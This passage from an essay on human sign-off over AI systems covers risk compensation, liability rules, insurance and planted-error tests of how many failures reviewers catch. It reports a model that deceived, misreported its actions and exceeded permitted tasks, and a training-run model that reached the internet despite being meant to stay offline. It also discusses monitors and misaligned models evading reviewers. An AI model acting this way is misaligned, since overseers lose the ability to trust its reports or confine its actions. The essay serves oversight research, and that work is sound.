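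The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that design makes a difference. A plan comes before the work starts and describes a whole task in terms the user can compare with what she wants. A request to run one command often gives her much less information to judge. But approving a good plan protects her only if the agent follows it. The researchers cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

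### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user.

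The model had improved in other ways, such as being less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A model that pushes through obstacles finishes more tasks, but some of those obstacles are meant to stop it. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

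This is some of the best evidence against premise 3 as it applies to leading developers. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up a planned release, when it could have promised users that they were "always in control", as it had with its earlier agent mode, and left them to catch the problems.

No approver could reliably make up for the faults it found. A user cannot refuse an action if the model never requests approval, or judge its work if it misreports what it did. Human sign-off therefore depends on at least two features of an aligned system: requesting approval when it should and reporting truthfully. A developer that wants sign-off to work has to test for both, so relying on people can create a need for verification as well as reduce it.

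One decision cannot show how OpenAI usually behaves. The company was under unusual scrutiny after several incidents, and outsiders know of the test results mainly from OpenAI's own account. GPT-6.1 Astra was also meant to do more complex work with less human help. OpenAI might have accepted the same results from a more closely supervised model, in which case premise 3 could still hold for that model.

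Jain said that the company's bar is particularly high for models it releases to users, which leaves open how high it is for models that only its staff use. DeepMind's safety case and Anthropic's figures on AI-led research both concern internal use. OpenAI had a warning about such use on 20 September, when a research model in training that was supposed to work offline reached the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, so it did not treat its staff's ability to step in as enough protection.

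Developers also devote resources to safety measures other than human approval. In a sample week in July, safety work took up about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development. The company warns that this measure is imperfect, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing power, and the figure does not show how much went to testing alignment. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', who could then measure how many faults Anthropic's supervisors catch. Neither DeepMind's safety case nor Anthropic's index includes that figure.

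## Whether weak sign-off is worse than none

Premise 4 holds that the verification lost because of sign-off is worth more than the protection gained. The difficulty is that even a supervisor who stops only one failure in ten provides some protection, so anyone who claims that people would be safer without her has to show that something better would take her place.

### What takes the reviewer's place

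An organisation can have both sign-off and verification, only one of them, or neither. Suppose an AI system would cause 100 harmful failures a year if nobody tested or reviewed it. Testing before release would prevent 40 of them, and a nominal reviewer would catch 10% of whatever remains.

| Safeguards | Failures that do harm |
|---|---:|
| Sign-off and verification | 54 |
| Verification only | 60 |
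| Sign-off only | 90 |
| Neither | 100 |

Removing a weak reviewer reduces failures only if it makes testing likely enough. Critics who call weak sign-off worse than none are comparing 90 failures with the reviewer to 60 with testing and no reviewer, but if the organisation removes her and still tests nothing, failures rise to 100. Suppose the chance of testing is zero while she is there and *p* once she has gone. Expected failures without her are then 100 − 40*p*, which is below 90 only when *p* exceeds 25%. More generally, *p* must exceed her catch rate divided by the share of failures that testing would prevent. If she catches 20% of failures, *p* must exceed 50%, and if she catches 40% or more, removing her cannot help.

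Having both the tests and the reviewer is better still, unless the reviewer spoils many good decisions. A regulator who can order the tests therefore has no safety reason to remove her. The harm comes from other people's reliance on her review, and they can stop relying on it while keeping her in place. Boeing could have kept pilots as a safeguard without assuming that they would react in about four seconds.

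Removing weak sign-off has had different results for different users of Claude Code. Anthropic replaced most user approvals with a more effective automated check, but users who had already turned off permission requests gave up a weak safeguard without necessarily getting another.

### A formal role can gain substance or replace it

Defenders of sign-off can argue that even a nominal role is worth keeping because it preserves a person's legal authority to refuse. A later government can give that person more time, better files and protection from dismissal. If the law has already assigned the decision to software, reformers must first re-establish the principle that a person should decide.

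Colorado's experience offers some support for this, because its legislators kept human review and the attorney general has since proposed rules that would make that review more than nominal. But the legislators also dropped the duty to examine the system, which supports the critics.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how a formal role can substitute for the thing it represents. US civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but left employers much room to decide what compliance meant. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures. An employer could have all of these and change little about whom it hired or promoted. Edelman argued that judges gradually came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

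Human sign-off could follow the same path. If regulators get used to seeing a reviewer's name in the file, lawyers will advise their clients to put one there, and after some years few people may remember that the law was supposed to prevent bad decisions. New York's rule on hiring software already works somewhat like this, because an employer can avoid an audit by describing how much weight its managers give to a score.

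But a symbolic role can also commit an organisation to more than it intended. Edelman recognised that the staff of an equal-opportunity office may start to press for real changes. Outsiders can do the same, as when Uber claimed that specialist staff had looked at its drivers' cases. This gave the drivers a claim to challenge in court, and they eventually won. A symbolic role seems most likely to become a real one where the people it affects know about it, can get the records and can afford to sue.

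### Reviewers who have to answer for the result

Another defence is that a named person who is liable for a decision has reason to ask for evidence about the system. A hospital consultant who could lose her licence over an AI's treatment plan may refuse to sign until she has seen how the software performed on patients like hers. If enough consultants refuse, the developer has to run the tests, and sign-off then increases verification.

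Holding the signer liable works only if her refusal can change something. The operator of Uber's test car faced prosecution for the crash, but she had no say over the one-second braking delay. A clerk who demands a validation study may be replaced by one who doesn't. The signer must also suspect that she would miss errors, but experiments by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people tend to overrate their own judgement. She may also find it easier to protect herself than to protect the patient, for instance by recording that she considered the advice carefully.

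Liability is therefore more likely to produce evidence when it falls on someone who controls the testing budget or can cancel the purchase, such as a hospital's medical director rather than most of its junior doctors. The defence is sound for some kinds of sign-off, but it is weakest for the nominal sign-off that most worries critics, because nominal reviewers mostly have little power.

### Peltzman and the seat belt

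Economists and psychologists have argued for half a century about whether safety measures make people careless. Risk compensation is their term for offsetting a safety measure by taking more risk. It differs a little from moral hazard because feeling safer is enough to cause it, even if the person taking the risk still bears the loss.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the American rules that had required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety devices in new cars from the 1960s. He compared actual deaths with the number that earlier trends predicted, and concluded that the rules had not reduced the highway death rate. He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians and that crashes that damaged property had become more common. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains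 that a safer car makes speed less risky, so a rational driver goes faster and gives back part of the added safety, though the theory doesn't predict how much.

Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some offset, but the direct protection from the devices appeared to be much larger. Later researchers concentrated on seat belt laws. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every American state and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts cannot protect. If belts made drivers reckless, more of these people should have died as belt use rose. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant increase in those deaths, and deaths among people in cars fell.

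Cohen and Einav also explained why some earlier studies had found an offset. People are more likely to put on a seat belt when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To avoid this problem, they looked at changes in belt use caused by new laws, and the apparent offset disappeared.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5 to 9% fall in deaths among car occupants, and the main estimates again showed no offset. A few alternative calculations did show one, including some that gave populous states more weight. The wider literature is less consistent than these two papers suggest. Vrolix describes a study of Britain's 1983 belt law in which casualties among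 car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, though the researchers were cautious about the cause.

Peltzman has since called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" in an interview published as Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He still defends the basic theory and says the remaining dispute is about how large the response is in particular cases.

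Seat belts also show that people can overrate a safeguard without being worse off for it. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the federal government's estimate of 5,536.

### Why an AI developer may offset more than a driver does

The seat belt studies are a good reason to distrust the assumption that a safeguard will cancel itself out. They are a weaker guide to nominal sign-off, because belts work well, and an increase in risk too small to matter for belts could matter a great deal for a nominal reviewer. Front-seat belts save 40 to 50% of the people who would otherwise die in a crash. If a belt prevents half of these deaths, the number of crashes that would kill an unbelted person has to double to cancel the benefit. If a reviewer catches 10% of an AI system's failures, an increase of just over 11% in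 those failures cancels the benefit of her review.

A seat belt also differs from a reviewer in that it reduces harm once a crash happens, whereas a reviewer is supposed to prevent the failure. Vrolix reports stronger evidence of risk compensation for measures that prevent accidents, such as antilock brakes, possibly because drivers feel the difference at once.

Vrolix also describes four conditions that James Hedlund, a traffic safety researcher, proposed in 2000 for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. They must notice the measure, it must affect them, they must have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and they must be free to change it. A developer that designs an approval step into its product notices it. The step affects the developer if it reduces the losses the developer expects to pay for. The developer also has something to gain, because cutting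 tests saves money and time. The freedom to change varies most, because a developer can cut voluntary tests whenever it likes but not tests that the law requires regardless of who signs.

Competition may increase the temptation to take more risk when safeguards are added. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes did not change the number of driver casualties on average, because drivers became more reckless as cars became safer. Racing drivers are paid to go fast, so they have a reason to use added safety to drive faster. An AI company that wants to release a model before its rivals has a similar reason to use added safety to move faster, although it can lose more than its lead if the model fails publicly.

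An average effect can also hide a larger effect on some people. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) matched Israeli police records for 2018 to about 2.6 million cars. Models with systems that warn the driver of danger had more speeding tickets, but only among drivers prone to break rules, whom the researchers identified by their parking tickets. The systems may not have caused the speeding, since people who buy cars with them may differ in other ways. If firms behave similarly, sign-off might change nothing at a careful company and give a careless one another excuse for carelessness, and a study of the average firm would find very little effect.

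Some differences suggest the opposite. A driver can speed up in a second without consulting anybody, whereas a company has to decide to cut its testing, and its engineers, customers or insurers may object. The driver who compensates is also the one wearing the belt, while an AI developer must first form a belief about the reviewer's diligence. The seat belt evidence doesn't cover this extra step. The step could weaken the effect or, if the developer never sees the reviewer at work, make the belief harder to correct.

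### Safeguards that protect very little

Two studies come closer to the nominal case because the safeguard gave little or no physical protection. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fitted an eye tracker to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants who wore the helmet took more risks in laboratory tasks, although it could not protect them from anything in those tasks and the researchers had introduced it only as a mount for the tracker. This is one laboratory study, and wearing a helmet is very different from setting a company's test budget.

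Painted pedestrian crossings are a better comparison. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005) compared five years of crashes at 1,000 marked crossings and 1,000 similar unmarked ones, none with a traffic light or stop sign. On two-lane roads, the paint made no difference. On multilane roads with more than about 12,000 vehicles a day, marked crossings without other improvements had a higher rate of pedestrian crashes than unmarked ones, even after the researchers allowed for how many people crossed.

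This looks like a weak safeguard that was worse than none, and engineers had long suspected that painted crossings gave people a false sense of security. But a companion study watched people before and after crossings were painted, and after the painting, pedestrians looked around slightly more before stepping out and drivers slowed by about one mile per hour. That study covered only two- and three-lane streets, however, while the clear increase in crashes was on busy multilane roads. The observers also could not see whether pedestrians expected drivers to stop.

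The researchers suggested another explanation. Children and older adults preferred the marked crossings, and some may have used them instead of walking to the nearest traffic light. The paint could do harm by attracting vulnerable people to a dangerous place, even if nobody became careless. An approval step could similarly lead people to use AI where its mistakes are more dangerous. A hospital might let a tool plan treatment for its sickest patients only because a doctor signs each plan, and those patients would suffer most from the mistakes she misses. This harm can occur even if the developer cuts no tests, so premise 4's comparison of lost verification with protection gained can omit part of the harm.

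The agency's remedy was to add traffic lights, raised islands in the middle of the road and measures to slow cars. It treated the paint as inadequate on its own, but did not conclude that the road should be left unmarked.

### When a common cause explains both

Low demand for safety can cause both an empty review and missing tests, and this objection weakens the existing evidence most. A company that cares only about looking compliant will hire the cheapest reviewer and skip the audit, even if neither choice causes the other. If so, removing the reviewer would not make the company do the audit.

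Critics can reply by pointing to the order of events in some cases. The New York employers set their audits aside only after the city's definition excused them, and Boeing's assumption about pilots came before the lower requirements. A general lack of interest in safety explains why these organisations took the opportunity to do less, but not why they had it. However, these are only a few cases, not a random sample.

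A simple comparison can also make sign-off look worse than it is. Careful organisations may add reviewers to their riskiest systems, so systems with sign-off would fail more often even if the reviewers did not cause the failures.

The evidence suggests that nominal sign-off does more harm than good when a rule, contract or risk assessment lets it replace a test that would otherwise have happened, and that test would have prevented more harm than the reviewer does. The danger grows if nobody traces missed failures back to the developer, or if the reviewer's presence leads people to use the system on riskier cases. Boeing's hazard rating comes close to meeting both conditions. New York's exemption clearly meets the first for some employers, but the audit it displaced was so narrow that the second is doubtful. For the leading AI developers, it is uncertain whether even the first condition is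 met.

### How a study could detect the harm

A researcher could study what changed when a human role began to count towards compliance. In January 2026, for example, FDA guidance extended an exemption to software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, but not to software that analyses medical images. If sign-off displaces verification, makers of the newly exempt products should start to run fewer validation studies than makers of image software, after allowing for earlier differences between them.

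Anderson and colleagues used a design that would suit this question. They tracked deaths for several years before and after each state's seat belt law and checked that trends had been similar beforehand. A break in the trend in the year the law changed is then much more persuasive than a simple difference between states. A similar study here would need confidential records from developers or test laboratories, since a company may test a product and publish nothing.

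Such a study would measure the effect of an exemption, which firms may use without believing that their reviewers catch errors. To test the effect of that belief separately, an experimenter could ask people who buy or develop AI to divide a fixed budget between testing and other work. One group would be told that a human approves every decision, a second that no human does, and a third that a human approves every decision and catches 10% of errors. If the first group spent less on testing than the third, overconfidence in the reviewer would be a likely reason. People may spend imaginary budgets differently from real ones, so the experiment would supplement the records rather than replace them.

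Budgets and audit counts can mislead by themselves, because testing may get cheaper and a firm can pay for an audit too shallow to find anything. Cohen and Einav learned about drivers' behaviour from people whom seat belts could not protect, and an AI researcher could do something similar by recording the system's decisions before any reviewer touches them. If this raw error rate rises after sign-off begins, relative to comparable systems without it, the developer may be taking less care. The researcher could also plant errors among the decisions to measure how often the reviewer catches them, and the two rates together would show whether more failures now get through. The researcher would also have to record which cases the organisation gives the system, in case it has started giving the system harder ones.

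## What would make human sign-off deserve the trust placed in it

Planting errors among real decisions is useful to researchers, and an organisation could also use the results to decide how much to rely on its own reviewers. Reformers have also suggested that governments demand proof that oversight works before adopting an algorithm, that courts make developers pay for failures that reviewers miss, and that insurers inspect the reviewers' skills.

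### Measuring the catch rate

People's tendency to overestimate how much a reviewer protects them (premise 2) is hard to correct while nobody knows how many failures she stops. A tester can measure this by adding known errors, unmarked, to the reviewer's usual queue and counting how many she rejects. The tester must remove any errors she approves before they take effect, and should also count the correct decisions she rejects, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error.

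Suppose a hospital plants 200 errors among an AI's treatment plans and its doctors stop 30. The estimated catch rate is 30/200, or 15%. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/200), about 2.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from about 10% to 20%. The hospital cannot tell whether the true rate is 12% or 18%, but it can rule out the 80% its patients may assume. With only 20 planted errors and three stopped, the estimate would still be 15%, but the interval would run from about 5% to 36%.

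Small tests are especially weak evidence that a reviewer will catch catastrophic errors, for which even a low miss rate matters. A reviewer who misses one such error in seven would still catch all 20 in a 20-error test about 5% of the time.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor substitute for this kind of test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible fault. They had run generic checks that were not designed to expose those defects.

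The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has a similar suggestion for organisations that make automated decisions. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to ensure that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a version for leading AI developers, where software does most of the checking. A company would plant flaws throughout its AI agents' work, such as a code change that secretly lets an attacker in, and report the share that neither its automated monitors nor its staff noticed. This would show whether people still catch problems when the monitors fail. The company should also publish separate catch rates for monitors and staff, because a good monitor can keep the combined miss rate low even when human review is nominal, as would have happened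 in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands.

A company could also count the real defects found after approval instead of planting any. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording, for each piece of AI-generated research work, what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with the review, which defects people later found and how serious they were. This count leaves out defects that nobody finds. If reviewers catch 15 defects and 35 more surface later, they seem to have caught 30%, but the true figure is 15% if another 50 never surface.

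### Paying for attention when errors are rare

An organisation can learn from measurement that its reviewers miss most errors, but this doesn't give the reviewers a reason to look harder. As the earlier bonus example showed, paying them for accuracy becomes very expensive when the AI rarely makes mistakes.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li prove that cleverer bonus schemes do not solve this problem, which they call incentive collapse. Their proof covers any payment that depends on which answers were correct, including bonuses for reaching a target, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. For a reviewer who values every extra dollar equally, the minimum payment still grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Each tenfold fall in the error rate therefore adds a fixed amount to the minimum, which has no upper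 limit. Random spot checks don't help because they mostly test cases the AI got right.

One proposed solution is to pay reviewers for their performance on sentinels, cases in which the organisation knows the right answer and deliberately makes the AI give a wrong one. The reviewer knows how common sentinels are but not which cases they are. She earns a bonus for each one she corrects, so she has a reason to check every case, however rare the AI's own errors become.

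In the paper's simplest example, a reviewer who puts in effort *e*, on a scale from 0 to 1, catches a share *e* of errors, and her effort costs her *e*²/2. If a share *ρ* of cases are sentinels and the bonus for catching one is *b*, she chooses *e* = *ρb*. In dollars, full attention to one case costs her 50 cents. If 5% of cases are sentinels and the bonus is $6, she catches 0.05 × 6, or 30%, of errors, and the organisation pays an average of 9 cents per case in bonuses. To reach 60%, it must double the bonus to $12, which raises the average payment to 36 cents. None of these figures depends on the AI's own error rate.

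The result depends on sentinels looking like ordinary cases. If reviewers can spot them easily, they can collect the bonuses and approve everything else. Yin, Su and Li suggest two ways to make sentinels. An organisation can alter correct AI answers, which is easy to do in large numbers but may look artificial. It can also reuse past AI mistakes that somebody corrected, which look natural but are in limited supply. In their experiments, Yin, Su and Li assume how people respond to pay and do not observe real reviewers.

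A bonus also cannot give a reviewer knowledge or authority she lacks. Many approvers are not employees, and a programmer who approves her own agent's commands, for example, has nobody to pay her for catching a planted one.

### Errors nobody thought to plant

A measured catch rate applies only to the mix of errors in the test. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of obvious errors and 5% of subtle ones. If a test contains equal numbers of each, the measured rate is 32.5%. If 90% of the system's real errors are subtle, the true rate is 10.5%.

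Testers seldom know what mix of errors reviewers will face in real work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All the systems missed the same seven errors, each an omission, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with no omissions would have made the systems look better. Litvak does not know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Testers also cannot assume that people miss the same kinds of errors as software, since the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

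Reusing past mistakes doesn't fully solve this. A mistake enters the collection only if somebody noticed it, so the collection over-represents errors that people can notice.

The problem is worst for a misaligned model that has learned to get past its reviewers, because testers can't plant examples of a strategy they haven't imagined. They could reduce the problem by paying specialists to invent errors that get past the reviewers, much as Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's automated check. Even so, the test is better at exposing bad oversight than at confirming good oversight, because reviewers who miss crude sabotage will probably miss subtle sabotage too, but those who catch crude sabotage may still miss the subtle kind.

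### Evidence before adoption

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green proposes institutional oversight as an alternative to human oversight policies. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, a public agency would have to justify the choice in writing and then win public approval. This would mainly block premise 3, the loss of verification.

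The agency would first ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. Trustworthiness requires rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and access to the code and training data. If a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, software could largely make the decision, and too much human involvement might make decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases they should also decide alone unless evidence shows the algorithm improves their decisions.

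If people and software are to work together, the agency must then show that the people can perform their role. Green proposes laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, who are cheaper and easier to recruit, and then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could perform the expected oversight. It would also need a plan for monitoring how staff use the algorithm after adoption, because this can change over time.

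Finally, the public or an elected body would review the report. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's approval after a public meeting.

This would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which could no longer cite a human reviewer as a reason to skip evidence, because it would need evidence about the reviewer too. The reports would also name the leaders who chose the system, so those leaders would find it harder to blame a junior official later.

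Green also warns that effective reviewers can make an unjust system harder to oppose, and measurement alone cannot remove this danger. If officials corrected every mistaken match by a police facial recognition system, critics would lose their argument about errors, but the police could still use the system to watch people who had done nothing wrong. Green therefore wants some uses banned outright, no matter how many errors reviewers catch.

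Institutional oversight depends on an elected body that can tell a good experiment from a poor one, and a city council may have no one who can. It also suits a fixed risk score better than an AI agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that thoroughly testing long sequences of actions would cost more than most organisations can afford. An agency could still test its reviewers on a sample of tasks, but approval based on that sample would cover much less of what the agent might do. Private companies also have no electorate to ask, although outside experts can review their safety cases.

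### Keeping the developer exposed

A developer may take less care once it has approval, so reformers also need to preserve its incentive to be careful. De Chiara and colleagues examine a liability rule that does this in their model of doctors who use AI. A doctor who follows the AI's advice without checking it pays for any harm that results. If she checks the advice and the patient is still harmed, the developer pays.

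The doctor therefore has a strong reason to check, and the developer has a reason to prevent the mistakes she would miss. This works against premise 3 because review reduces what the developer pays only by the share of failures it stops. The developer then has a reason to help doctors catch more mistakes, perhaps by showing them its software's sources. The RISE Act would do nearly the opposite by protecting developers when a professional uses their product.

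In the model, doctors check more under this rule than they would if either side were always liable, and some of the extra checking is wasteful. But when the AI is only moderately accurate, the rule can produce both careful review and investment in better software.

The rule is hard for courts to apply. A doctor must be able to prove that she checked. The court may also have to establish what she found, to prevent the abuse described earlier, in which she finds a hallucination and operates anyway. De Chiara and colleagues warn that the litigation might cost too much. A computer log can show that she had an explanation open for four minutes, but not that she thought about it. Testing her with planted errors could show how carefully she usually checks, but the court would still need evidence that she checked this patient's plan.

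The incentive can also disappear as the AI improves. Once its advice is usually right, doctors may decide that checking is not worth the effort and accept the liability themselves. The developer then pays no damages, so the rule gives it no reason to improve its software further. De Chiara and colleagues find that, above a certain level of accuracy, always holding the developer liable works better. Legislators would therefore have to replace the conditional rule at about the time doctors stopped checking, and they might not notice when that happened.

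### Insuring the people who catch the errors

Reviewers can also lose the skill to catch mistakes as software takes over more of the work. In the theoretical preprint *Insuring the Fallback*, Andreas Bauer (2026) asks how a professional firm could prove to clients that it has kept that skill. Bauer works for a compliance firm in Estonia, the kind of business that might gain from more auditing.

Bauer proposes that a firm promise to compensate a client if the AI fails and the firm's staff don't catch the failure. The promise costs a skilled firm less because it pays less often. Suppose, using values Bauer chose for illustration, that the AI fails in 25% of jobs and clients can prove an uncaught failure 60% of the time. Skilled staff catch about 84% of failures and unskilled staff 17%. A promise to pay $100 then costs the skilled firm an average of $2.43 per job and the unskilled firm $12.41.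 If the promise lets a firm charge $6 more, only the skilled firm gains by making it, so clients can take it as a sign of skill.

Most firms would need an insurer to back a large promise, but insurance can stop the promise from distinguishing skilled firms from unskilled ones. This happens when the insurer covers the whole promise and charges every firm the same premium, which would be about $7.41 before the insurer's own costs if half the firms are skilled. To restore the difference, the insurer has to inspect training logs, staffing rosters and drills in handling unusual cases, and charge unskilled firms more. Bauer finds that coverage from an insurer that doesn't inspect firms does not widen the range of jobs over which a given promise can separate the skilled from the unskilled.

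In this model, an insurer acting alone would choose not to inspect firms. Inspections cost money, and if skilled and unskilled firms pay the same premium, inspecting them would also end a profitable overcharge to the skilled ones. Bauer therefore suggests a disclosure standard, so that firms could pay for a known level of inspection. If too much of what the insurer learns becomes public, the firm's promise becomes redundant, which would hurt the market in promises but not patients, who would have the information anyway.

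This proposal mostly concerns the first two premises, because it rewards firms for keeping capable reviewers and gives clients a better reason to believe in them. It does not test the AI. Bauer also acknowledges that no study measures how catch rates change with the amount of practice people get. In the model, it is possible that no firm makes such a promise, even where promises could work. A promise is worth only what the client can collect, which may be far less than the losses from a catastrophic failure.

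### How much a human role should count for

These proposals share the principle that human review should reduce other safety duties only as much as its measured effect justifies. Green would give oversight no credit without evidence that it works, and insurance adds nothing to Bauer's certificates without inspection. Under the conditional liability rule, the developer's savings depend directly on how many failures reviewers stop.

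A regulator could apply the principle by capping the harmful failures an AI system may cause, say at 20 a year. If reviewers catch a share *c* of failures, the software itself may produce up to 20/(1 − *c*). If the regulator accepted a company's unsupported claim of an 80% catch rate, the company could release software that produces 100 failures a year. If the doctors reviewing the software's output caught 30 of 200 planted errors, a cautious regulator would use the lower end of the confidence interval, 10%, and allow about 22. The doctors would still be worth having, but the software would have to be almost as safe as if nobody reviewed it.

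The credit should apply only to the kind of failure that was tested. A company should still audit for racial bias even if its pharmacists catch most dosing errors. There should be no credit where nobody can measure the effect, as with hidden misalignment. This rule would also narrow New York's exemption for hiring software. An employer would have to show how many unfair rejections its managers reverse, which would be difficult if the software discards most applicants before a manager sees them.

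### Cost, gaming and misplaced trust in certificates

Small organisations could reasonably object that the test would take them too long. If one case in 20 contains a planted error, a clinic needs 4,000 cases to test its doctors on 200 errors. At 20 cases a day, that takes 200 working days, while an insurer that reviews 5,000 claims a day could finish in one. Clinics could pool their results, but their doctors may have very different workloads. It would be fairer to require the test only of organisations seeking an exemption. The clinic could instead use software that meets the full standard without relying on a reviewer.

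Organisations will also have reason to game a measure that saves them money. They might plant easy errors, lighten workloads during the test or warn staff that it is coming. An outside tester could choose the errors and the dates, though a company that pays the tester may look for a lenient one. Reviewers could raise their score by rejecting anything unusual, so the regulator would need to limit wrongful rejections too. Reviewers should know that tests happen, both for fairness and because secret tests would damage trust once discovered.

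A successful test could also become a new source of false assurance. A hospital that passes may advertise "independently tested human oversight" in its brochure, and this may reassure patients much as "a doctor checks every plan" once did. A software update could make the result out of date. A certificate would mislead less if it gave the catch rate and its margin of error, the kinds of error tested, the software version and an expiry date. Patients who read "Doctors stopped 15% of planted dosing errors in March" would know roughly how much protection to expect.
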